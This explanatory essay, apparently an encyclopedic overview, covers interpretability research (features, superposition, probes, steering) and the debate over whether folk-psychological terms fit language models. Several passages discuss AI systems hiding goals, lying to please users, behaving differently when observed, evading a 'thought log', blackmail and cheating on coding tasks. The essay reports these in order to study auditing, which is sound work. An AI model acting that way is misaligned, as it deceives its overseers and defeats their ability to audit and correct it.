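# Interpretability findings that did not fit folk-psychological categories

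## Folk psychology and the parts of a network that researchers read

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks turn their inputs into outputs. A neural network, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, are set by an automatic training process. Even the engineers who ran the training do not know what most parts of the calculation do. Researchers who look inside often describe what they find in the words people use for one another, saying that the model knows a fact, wants an outcome or is afraid. These words fit some findings easily but not others. How much that matters depends on what the words imply and on what the researchers measured.

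### Predicting what Alice will do

Folk psychology is the philosophers' name for the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give the example of Alice, who wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do so from her office. Anyone who knows both facts will expect her to go to her office, even without knowing anything about her brain.

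In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, the philosopher Paul Churchland (1981) wrote out the rule behind such predictions. If a person desires that p, believes that q would bring p about, and is able to do q, then the person does q, unless another desire or a better way of getting p intervenes. The letters p and q stand for propositions (statements that can be true or false), here "the e-mail gets sent" and "Alice goes to her office". The prediction requires both the desire and the belief, since Alice might want the e-mail sent but think that the office network is down. Churchland lists similar rules for emotions, such as that a person who fears that p desires that p be false.

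The practice depends on assumptions about what goes on inside Alice, which Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity. They are that beliefs and desires are separate states, that each has a content, and that they cause behaviour and further beliefs and desires. People assume the states are separate when they talk about forgetting. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. People also assume it when they talk about causes. Suppose that Alice also wanted to see her research assistant, whom she expected to find at the office. Either desire could have sent her there, and common sense supposes that there is a fact about which one did. People also assume that the states last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whether or not they have thought about it this month.

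The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) separates "heavy-duty" readings, on which a belief is a real inner cause, from "light-duty" ones, on which talk of beliefs is a useful way to predict behaviour and implies little about the machinery. A strange finding inside a network can count against the heavy-duty reading, but it is much less clear that it could count against the light-duty one. The entry also reports Peter Carruthers's argument that beliefs and desires, as usually understood, are a poor explanation of human habits, fast skilled performance and much action driven by feeling. A network that does not fit folk psychology therefore does not necessarily differ from humans.

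### Reading a network: the Golden Gate Bridge

A language model that receives the words "The orange bridge in San Francisco is called the" gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and a good model will put most of the probability on "Golden". At each word position, the model has a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn computes something from this list and adds the result back in, so if x is the list before a step and f(x) is what the step computes, the list afterwards is x + f(x). Part of each layer carries information from earlier positions to later ones, which is how "orange" and "San Francisco" can affect the prediction at the end of the phrase. The rest passes the list through a hidden layer of units called neurons. A neuron's output on a given input is a single number, called an activation. Researchers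 also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that a larger part of the network produces.

A single neuron rarely responds to one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and nothing else. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A feature is a pattern of activation, often across many neurons, that researchers treat as standing for one thing. In the simplest picture, a feature is a direction d in the space of activations, and it is active to the extent that the list of activations x points along d, as measured by the product x · d. In 2024 a team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large list. One responds to the Golden Gate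 Bridge. Researchers also look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out one computation. A circuit in this example would include whatever parts take in "orange", "bridge" and "San Francisco", activate the bridge feature and raise the probability of "Golden".

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the bridge feature to show how much evidence such a label needs. The Anthropic team found that many different descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, activated the feature, and so did pictures of it. But the feature could still have stood for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks. The team therefore also checked when the feature was most strongly active, and found that this happened only when the bridge was present in the input.

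All of this evidence is correlational, and so is the result of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. A researcher might collect activations from a thousand texts, half of them about the bridge, and fit a list of weights w and a threshold b so that w · x exceeds b when the activations x come from a bridge text and not otherwise. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain the information in a form that a classifier can extract, but the model's later layers may not use it.

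To show that part of a network causes a behavior, researchers have to interfere with it. Steering means adding or removing a feature's pattern while the model runs, for example by replacing x with x + αd, where α sets the strength. The Anthropic team held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, and Claude then brought up the bridge whatever the subject. Before steering, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was an AI and had none, but under steering it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Ablation means switching off part of the network to see what changes. To ablate the bridge feature, a researcher would subtract from x its component along d and check whether the model could still complete the sentence.

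Steering a feature at ten times its maximum puts the model in a state it does not reach in normal use, so the experiment shows that the feature can drive the output but leaves some doubt about how much it does so at ordinary strength. An ablation that changes nothing may only mean that the network can produce the same word another way.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the bridge feature is a working counterpart of a human concept, since it unifies many descriptions of one object and affects what the model does. That seems fair, but a belief requires more than a concept, because it must be something that can be true or false, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco," and not just "the Golden Gate Bridge." Beckmann and Queloz put grasping facts on a separate tier, which requires a model to connect features.

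### Four ways a finding can fail to fit

A finding about a network can sit badly with everyday ideas about minds for quite different reasons, and these need separate names.

- Unit misfit: the part under study does not stand for one thing. A neuron might respond to the bridge and also to legal citations.
- Concept misfit: the part responds to something consistent, but the something has no ordinary name. Beckmann and Queloz mention a mild case, a feature for "transit infrastructure" that is active on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and also on wormholes.
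- Procedure misfit: the steps from input to answer are not steps that a person would use. The network might, for instance, run several unlike methods in parallel on one problem.
- Role misfit: a state has the label of a belief, desire or emotion and does not do the work of one. By Churchland's rule, fear of an outcome should bring with it a desire to avoid the outcome. A "fear" feature that changed the model's vocabulary and had no effect on its choices would fail this test.

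Only role misfit is strictly a failure of folk psychology. Someone who predicts that Alice will go to her office makes no claim about her individual brain cells, the procedures her brain follows, or whether it divides up the world as an English dictionary does. Churchland counts it against folk psychology that it cannot explain many things, including the ability to catch a fly ball on the run, but failing to explain something is different from being wrong about it. The fielder's desire to catch the ball still explains why the fielder ran, however the brain works out where to run.

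The other misfits still matter to an auditor who is trying to find out what a model is aiming at. Suppose the auditor suspects that a model aims to keep its users talking. The auditor has to find a state that plays the role of that desire, one that combines with the model's information about a particular user and leads to whichever reply will keep that user talking longest. If the feature under test also stands for politeness, steering it will change both, and the auditor will not know which change altered the reply. If it stands for something close to "keep them talking" that English has no word for, the auditor will draw the wrong predictions from the label. And if the model gets from information to reply by unfamiliar steps, the auditor may not recognise where belief and desire are supposed to combine. An auditor who works from the internals has to deal with all three problems before testing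 whether a state plays the role of a desire.

### The older debate on networks and belief

Philosophers argued in the 1980s and 1990s over whether neural networks have any states that play the role of beliefs and desires. The networks of the time, called connectionist models, were tiny. Churchland had argued against folk psychology more generally in 1981. He held that it is a theory, and a poor one, because it explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks and fits badly with neuroscience. He expected a finished brain science to do away with beliefs and desires, a position called eliminative materialism. Neural networks later gave him an idea of what might replace them. In a 1989 passage quoted in the philosopher Andy Clark's *Dealing in Futures*, Churchland describes cognition as "high-dimensional activation vectors being transformed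 into other such vectors", with no sentences involved. Matthew J. Brown, a former doctoral student of Churchland's, argues in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that this account applies to present-day language models with only minor changes.

Ramsey and colleagues illustrated the argument with a small network that had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to judge whether 16 propositions were true, including "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Cats have gills" (false). After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not in the training set. Each unit and weight helped to encode many propositions. They trained a second network on the same list plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places,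 and none of the differences could be identified as the added fact. Ramsey and colleagues argued that it makes no sense to ask whether such a network's information about dogs' fur played a part in a given answer, though people ordinarily ask this kind of question about Alice's two desires. They concluded that if human memory works in the same way, there are no such things as beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues also conceded that their argument would be seriously threatened if someone discovered a hidden encoding in which each proposition had its own separable state, though they thought their critics had to show that one was likely. Interpretability researchers now have tools to search for such an encoding. A feature that they can turn up or down by itself, and whose part in a particular answer they can test, partly matches what Ramsey and colleagues doubted anyone would find. But the bridge feature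 represents a concept, not a proposition. Ramsey and colleagues had also already objected to equating beliefs with patterns of activation, because beliefs endure and a pattern of activation lasts only as long as the input that produces it.

Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, shared Churchland's doubt that beliefs are separate items in the head but denied that this made them unreal. We can easily predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at them, but we have no hope of making the same prediction by tracing photons to the eye and neurotransmitters to the muscles. Dennett held that a pattern is real if it makes prediction this much easier, and that beliefs are real enough so long as we can keep predicting as well as we do by talking about them. Clark similarly held that "believes" describes the skills and dispositions of a whole creature, however fragmentary its inner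 workings turn out to be. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes the point by noting that quantum physics does not vindicate the everyday picture of solid objects, but this does not mean there are no tables or chairs.

Dennett accepted that two observers could attribute different beliefs and desires to the same woman, both predict her behaviour well for many years, and still disagree about whether she will kill herself. On his view, there need be no deeper fact about which attribution describes her real beliefs. This is awkward for auditing, because two accounts of a model's aims could do equally well on every test and disagree about the one situation the auditor cares about. Dennett did allow that someone who studied the mechanism in enough detail might have predicted the act, although whoever did so would no longer be interpreting the woman's beliefs and desires. An auditor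 with access to a model's weights can at least attempt a similar study of the model.

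## Four views of what the strange findings mean

Researchers who agree about what they found inside a network can still disagree about what follows from it. The misfit-is-real view is that human concepts do not capture how models work inside. The faulty-tools view is that the internals looked strange because researchers used poor tools or studied the wrong units. The higher-level view is that everyday mental terms do not fit the machinery but do fit something it produces, such as the character a chatbot presents or the states it can report. The behaviour-first view is that researchers should decide which mental terms apply to a model by testing predictions of its behaviour, whatever labels they have put on its parts. A person can hold more than one of these views. Someone who thinks every neuron in a model is easy to interpret might still doubt that the model wants anything.

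### The misfit is real

In one experiment, Claude seemed to use one mechanism to answer that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, explained this by comparing a language model to a book. If one page of a book calls pizza the best food and a later page says pasta is, it would be a mistake to ask which the book really prefers, because a book is a collection of passages and has no preferences. A person who gives contradictory answers has usually made a mistake, changed their mind or lied, but none of these explanations need apply when separate parts of a network produce the answers.

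Training gives some reason to expect this. In its longest stage, the model learns to predict the next word of existing text, written by people who disagree with one another. To predict them all well, the model has to produce each opinion in the right place, but it does not have to reconcile them. There may therefore be no answer when an auditor asks what such a model "really" wants.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a powerful AI will have definite preferences, but ones foreign to humans. Their main argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped organisms reproduce, but someone who knew only this could not easily have predicted that humans would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails. Similarly, they argue, developers who know what they rewarded in training cannot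 work out what the resulting AI will want once it has more power. They think a model's friendly conversation is weak evidence that its preferences are like ours, because developers trained it repeatedly until it talked that way.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize and were answering its critics, object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers almost no evidence from existing models. The closest they found was a list of six kinds of incident in the book's online appendix, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and antisemitic posts by Grok. They argue that humans also blackmail, cheat and hate, so these incidents fit a theory of "human drives" at least as well as one of "alien drives". They also reject the analogy between training and natural selection, because natural selection can only alter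 the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every weight in the network directly. They think training is more like an upbringing, which has fairly predictable results. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably come to condemn it too.

I find the complaint about evidence convincing as far as the six incidents go.

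Human-like misbehaviour by a model is weak evidence that its motives are foreign. It is also weak evidence that they are human, because a model trained on human writing would probably misbehave in recognisably human ways whatever went on inside it. The comparison between training and a child's upbringing is also imperfect, because a child starts with a human brain that is already good at picking up the norms of other humans. Neither side can strengthen its case much by studying behaviour alone, which is one reason to examine models' internals.

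The two arguments for misfit are hard to reconcile. If a model resembles Batson's book, it has no stable aim for an auditor to find. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a model to have a stable aim, but one that an auditor would not recognise or predict.

Beckmann and Queloz take a middle position: models understand some things, but in a very different way from people. They describe three tiers of understanding, for concepts, facts and principles. At the highest tier, principles, a circuit yields many facts without storing each one. But a model can run many mechanisms in parallel on the same problem, so such a circuit may operate alongside memorised answers and rough shortcuts, all of which may affect the output. People can hold little in mind at once, so they benefit more than a large network does from replacing many cases with one rule. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that researchers should ask how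 models understand, rather than treat whether they do as a yes-or-no question. If they are right, an auditor needs to find more than one sensible mechanism behind an answer, because a different mechanism may dominate the next time.

### The tools were faulty

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped build the original case that networks are tangled, and now thinks that case was wrong. It attributed the tangle to superposition. If a network overlaps unrelated features merely because they do not interfere, many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so the one a researcher finds carries almost no information. The researcher then has to untangle the network first, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and study the autoencoder's features instead of the network's own parts.

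In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the groupings are not arbitrary and that researchers can skip this step. Cammarata attributes most neurons that seem to do several unrelated jobs to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron picks up new triggers during training by extending its existing ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had watched the neuron develop would see an obvious connection between the letters and the phrase that the finished list of triggers does not reveal.

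Poor tools can also make an interpretable neuron look meaningless. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated passages as well, but inspection showed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool used only the text before each word, so it missed this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also study both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output, and find neurons more readable than earlier work suggested.

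The essay attracted excitement and scepticism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

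Hilton and Cammarata could both be largely right, just as a person may be able to read any page of an encyclopaedia and have read almost none of it. The point about combinations is a more serious problem for anyone looking for beliefs, because a neuron for the Titanic, like the bridge feature, represents at best a concept. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, this would remove unit misfit and some concept misfit, but it would still be unclear whether any state functions as a belief or desire.

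The faulty-tools view also risks becoming impossible to refute. If a strange finding persists after one improvement in the tools, a defender can always blame the remaining tools. The view is most useful when its defenders name the faulty tool and show that the finding disappears when they replace it, as with the Titanic neuron.

### Mental terms fit at a higher level

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability researchers should aim to find a model's propositional attitudes, meaning its beliefs, desires and other attitudes to propositions. A list of active concepts leaves out what an auditor most needs to know, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a model that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". The auditor also needs to know the model's attitude to the proposition. A model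 might represent that a war has broken out because it believes this, because it is supposing it for the sake of argument, or because it has war as a goal.

The long-term goal is a system for what Chalmers calls thought logging, which would take the facts about a model's computation and produce a running list of its attitudes. A very simple log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A better log would also link each attitude to the earlier attitudes that were the reasons for it, and to the mechanism that produced it. A model may have infinitely many attitudes (anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q", for every q), so the log would have to include only those that are active or important.

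Chalmers draws on two ideas from the philosophy of mind to decide what a state represents. The first is based on information, so a state represents cats if it is active when cats are present. The second is based on use, so a state represents cats if it leads to behaviour directed at cats. Probing tests for information and steering tests for use, and in at least one case the two agree. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and a probe could read from its activations whether a particular square, such as e4, held a black tile. When they altered the activations so that the probe read "white", the network's next moves suited a board with a white tile there. The state carries a proposition that can be true or false, "There is a black tile on e4", and it guides what the network does, so it comes much closer to a belief than the Golden Gate Bridge feature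 does.

Current methods are far from producing a thought log. Researchers must train each probe on examples whose truth is already known, so probes will not find a goal that nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected features, but these are mostly concepts. No method reliably distinguishes a goal from a belief with the same content. Chalmers also grants that a sophisticated AI could find ways to evade the log.

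Chalmers does not require a model to have separate parts for separate beliefs, and would replace "belief" and "desire" with new categories if they worked better. These generalised attitudes would include map-like representations and even the "goal" of a thermostat set to 70 degrees. This flexibility makes the proposal hard to refute, and is a partial concession to those who think the misfit is real. But Chalmers keeps one commitment, close to Churchland's rule, that a system will tend to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. The proposal would fail if no assignment of goals and beliefs to a model made that true.

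In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models meet this condition. They first ask whether models represent the world at all, using five tests drawn from rival philosophical theories. An internal state should carry information, cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and owe its role to a process of selection such as training. They argue that language models have states that pass all five. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these mixed. Agents that write software break a goal into steps, test their work and revise their plans when something fails, which is natural to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. However, the user supplies the goal, and several stages of training plus the user's instructions may pull the agent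 in different directions.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is that a small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say whatever serves it, in which case the inconsistency is a sign of lying rather than of missing beliefs. An auditor's findings from one conversation may not apply to the next if each creates a new agent. If the model is lying, the findings may still apply, but the auditor cannot take its answers at face value.

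Others who hold the higher-level view apply mental terms to a persona, a character whose traits show in the model's output. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology much as one would about a human's. Philosophers disagree about what this character is.

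- Realists think that the character exists and has mental states. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) contains a defence of this position, on which the character belongs to the conversation and not to any one model. Nobody can feasibly predict the conversation from the underlying computation alone, so by Dennett's standard the character's beliefs are real enough.
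- Simulationists think that the model simulates the character, without necessarily having the character's beliefs and desires itself.
- Fictionalists think that the model generates the character as an author does. The argument in *Fictionalism about Personas* is that realists cannot explain how training would give rise to the character's mental states, and that simulationism runs into conceptual difficulties if taken literally.

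Describing models as role-playing may hide these differences. Dung and Thormann (2026) note that the term "role-play" lets researchers describe a model in terms of beliefs and desires while denying that it has either, and that researchers use the term in several ways that may contradict one another.

Under all three positions, you can predict the Assistant's next reply by asking what such a character would say, so ordinary conversation will not decide between them. The difference shows up if something in the model has aims the character lacks. A novelist can write an honest narrator while planning to mislead the reader, and an auditor who studied only the narrator would not discover the plan. *The Persona Selection Model* calls it an important open question whether there are sources of agency outside the Assistant.

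### Behaviour comes first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that many philosophers use too fragile a method to look for beliefs inside a model. These philosophers list what a belief does, search for an internal state that does those things, and conclude that the model has beliefs if they find one. The paper's main objection is that states that are not beliefs can pass the same checks.

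Their main example is acceptance, a state that the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. A defence lawyer may assume in court that a client is innocent without believing it. The assumption guides what the lawyer says, fits with the lawyer's other assumptions and comes up in many parts of the case, so it passes most tests for belief. People can tell the two apart because a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another, while an acceptance depends on what is at stake, so the lawyer may drop the assumption at home. A probe trained on sentences labelled "true" and "false" cannot distinguish the two, since either state could predict the labels. A researcher would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and observe what the model does.

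The labels used to train a probe can also be ambiguous. Sentences that are true are usually also sentences that experts believe, so a probe could pick up either property. In the Othello network, researchers got very different results when they labeled tiles as black or white than when they labeled them by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. A defender of the faulty-tools view could also cite this example, since the network looked stranger when researchers used the wrong categories.

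Friedman and Duede find a similar problem with attributing intentions to models. The philosopher Iwan Williams studied models that pick the last word of a rhyming couplet in advance. He noted that when a model had picked "hat", the alternative "cat" still affected how it wrote the line, and he took this as a sign that the model lacked the commitment of a human intention. But people who commit to a plan often keep a second one available and carry out the first in a way that leaves room for it, so the same internal finding could reflect either a weak intention or a sophisticated one.

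They propose starting with behaviour and widely varying the model's training, standing instructions, prompt, available tools and conversation so far. They ask for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. They discuss a study in which Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and also had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the question or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Anyone deploying a model for long conversations can use this result without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

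Internal study is still useful. Friedman and Duede give an example from neuroscience about fish that sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. Experimenters had long studied how the fish responded to signals applied across the whole body. They realised only when they watched the fish hunt that such signals come mostly from other fish and that prey produce narrower ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

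Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reaches a similar position for practical reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues explain why they moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They recommend choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a task on which they can measure progress, and trying the simplest method first. If a probe catches dangerous requests more reliably than reading the conversation does, it is worth using, even if nobody can say whether it detects a belief, an acceptance or something with no name. Nanda's reaction to Cammarata's essay fits this approach; Nanda called it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

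Putting behaviour first works least well in the situations that worry auditors most, which are those nobody has tested. Friedman and Duede accept that results from one context may not hold in another, and regard the resulting slow progress as suitably cautious. They also acknowledge that a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. A model that hid its aim well could pass every behavioural test its auditors thought of. Nanda's approach has a related limit, because measuring progress requires knowing the right answer, and nobody knows the real aims of a deployed model. Researchers partly get around this by deliberately training models to have a known flaw or hidden goal, called model organisms, and checking whether a method finds it.

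### Where the views predict different results

Holders of the four views should expect different answers to the following questions.

- Does one neuron carry one meaning? Cammarata expects that it usually does, or at least that its meanings are related. If superposition is the right explanation, many neurons will remain arbitrary mixtures however good the tools become.
- Does a single direction in activation space hold a whole concept? If not, defenders of the faulty-tools view will expect researchers to find some other simple shape that does. Those who think the misfit is real will expect some structures that match no human concept.
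- Do models reach answers by the steps a person would take? Beckmann and Queloz expect several mechanisms at once. Chalmers could accept this, as long as the model's goals and beliefs still predicted what it did.
- Can a model report how it reached an answer? The higher-level view gains if the states that a model can report also drive its reasoning, as some recent work on an internal "workspace" suggests. It loses if the reports are merely the explanations a person would give.
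- Does a model keep one record of what it takes to be true? Batson's comparison with a book implies that it need not. A useful thought log would require something more unified, at least within one conversation.
- Do goals, traits and emotions inside a model work as their names suggest? If they do, steering a state labelled "fear" should change what the model chooses as well as the words it uses.
- Can people grasp a concept for which they have no word? Chalmers thinks that new notation could capture such concepts, if imperfectly. On the strongest version of the misfit view, some of them would resist any translation.
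- Can an auditor find a hidden goal when the model's concepts are uncertain? Nanda and others who judge methods by their results would compare auditors who have access to the internals with auditors who have only the model's behaviour, and see who finds the goal more often.

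## Does one neuron carry one meaning?

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, discusses the most famous example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When researchers generated many images to activate neurons of this kind, they got only cats and cars. If the neuron detected a property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, the images should have shown other sleek things too.

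*Zoom In* also presented the original example of superposition, a circuit that seemed to show how such neurons form. One layer had a feature for cars, and in the next layer that feature appeared to spread across several neurons for dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car feature there so that later layers could recover it from the combination of neurons.

### The arithmetic of superposition

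Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out when overlapping features would reduce a network's errors. Their toy network compresses a list x of n feature values into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction in h that stands for feature i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ as close to x as possible. For a single feature, the calculation is:

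x′ᵢ = ReLU((Wᵢ · Wᵢ)xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term comes from the feature itself. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with Wᵢ. Without the ReLU, the network can do little better than keep the m most important features and drop the rest. The ReLU can remove some of the interference, which lets the network keep more features.

Suppose there are five equally important features and h has only two numbers. The best arrangement for rare features spaces the five directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart. If each direction has length 1, neighbouring features overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the others by cos 144°, or about −0.81. When only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1, WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros. A bias of −0.31 removes the two unwanted positive numbers but also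 cuts the correct value from 1 to 0.69. The network can correct this by lengthening every direction to about 1.2 and using a bias of about −0.45, which makes the output (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the same as the input.

The arrangement can fail badly when two features are on together. If features 1 and 3 are both on, they largely cancel each other out, while feature 2, whose direction lies between them, gets a contribution from each. The network then outputs zero for features 1 and 3, even though they are on, and about 0.45 for feature 2, which is off.

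Whether sharing reduces the overall error therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each of the five is on 1% of the time, independently, two or more will be on together in about one input in 1,000. A network that reserved its two numbers for two of the features and ignored the other three would make errors on about 3% of inputs. But if each feature is on half the time, two or more coincide in 81% of inputs, and sharing works poorly. Most things that a language model has to represent are rare. For example, few passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge. A real model also has much more room, since two random directions in a list of 5,000 numbers typically overlap by only about 0.014.

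Suppose the two numbers in h are neurons, each feature's direction has length 1, and feature 1 lies along the first neuron. That neuron's activations for the five features are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it responds to all of them. Rotating all the directions together, or swapping features between directions, would change what each neuron responds to without changing the network's error. Superposition therefore implies that a neuron's mixture of meanings is arbitrary.

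The toy network shows that superposition can be useful, but not that it explains the cat-and-car neuron. Neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. In a network with two features and two neurons, for example, each feature could have its own neuron. But if one feature raises the activation of both neurons, and the other raises the first and lowers the second, both neurons respond to both features.

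### The evidence against neurons, and its reversal

In 2023, studying single neurons looked close to hopeless. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, which, as Cammarata explains, meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. That year, an OpenAI project to automate neuron explanations, which Cammarata had started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the field stopped treating neurons as the basic unit and trained sparse autoencoders to find better units.

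Cammarata returned to InceptionV1 and now rejects both classic examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Cammarata traces the cat-and-car neuron to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Cammarata also rejects the claim that the network spreads its car feature into dog neurons, because no later part of the network reads the combination. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure this second example was thought to show.

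In the main experiment, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. In the retrained network, which had the same size and training data, 99–100% were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This tests superposition, which predicts that a network with fewer neurons will combine more unrelated things in each. Instead, the smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular cars.

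An advocate of superposition could reply that the new network is a different network, and that the old one may still have been tangled. Cammarata partly answers this by retraining the original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers. Cammarata followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret and found them expanding into adjacent, reasonable territory. But deciding what counts as adjacent takes judgement, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

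The claims about language models use a slightly different unit. In many recent models, a neuron calculates two numbers from the incoming list x and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns strongly negative ones into nearly zero, so g · x acts as a gate. The activation a can be positive or negative, depending on u · x. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a list of numbers fixed after training. A positive activation therefore adds w and a negative one subtracts it, and the two can serve different functions. Cammarata counts them separately, as two "poles" of the neuron.

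In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how far the auditor looks into weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly on red campaign hats and on people connected with him, which could be counted as one job or several.

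The two projects studied different models, used different tools and counted different things, so their figures don't show that the share of interpretable neurons rose from 1.7% to 90% in three years. An automatic explanation could fail in 2023 because the explainer was poor, and a pole can have one main job in 2026 while also responding to other things. The comparison suggests that much of the apparent mixing of meanings came from researchers' methods, but it cannot show how much.

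### Predicting and simulating neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in ways that depend less on a rater's judgement. All five authors, including Cammarata, are at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its neurons belong to separate groups, called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few groups to use on each token (a word or piece of a word).

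When researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token, the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strong activations, which are also the ones people find easiest to describe. This weakens the older objection that single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each carries several meanings, because a neuron may look polysemantic due to weak activations that the model hardly depends on.

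Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons caused each neuron to activate and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. There were exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers then tested what they could do with the descriptions alone.

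- A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The second model also estimated the neuron's activation on each token. Switching off the neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting the estimated activations in its place recovered 73% of the damage that this method could at best repair.
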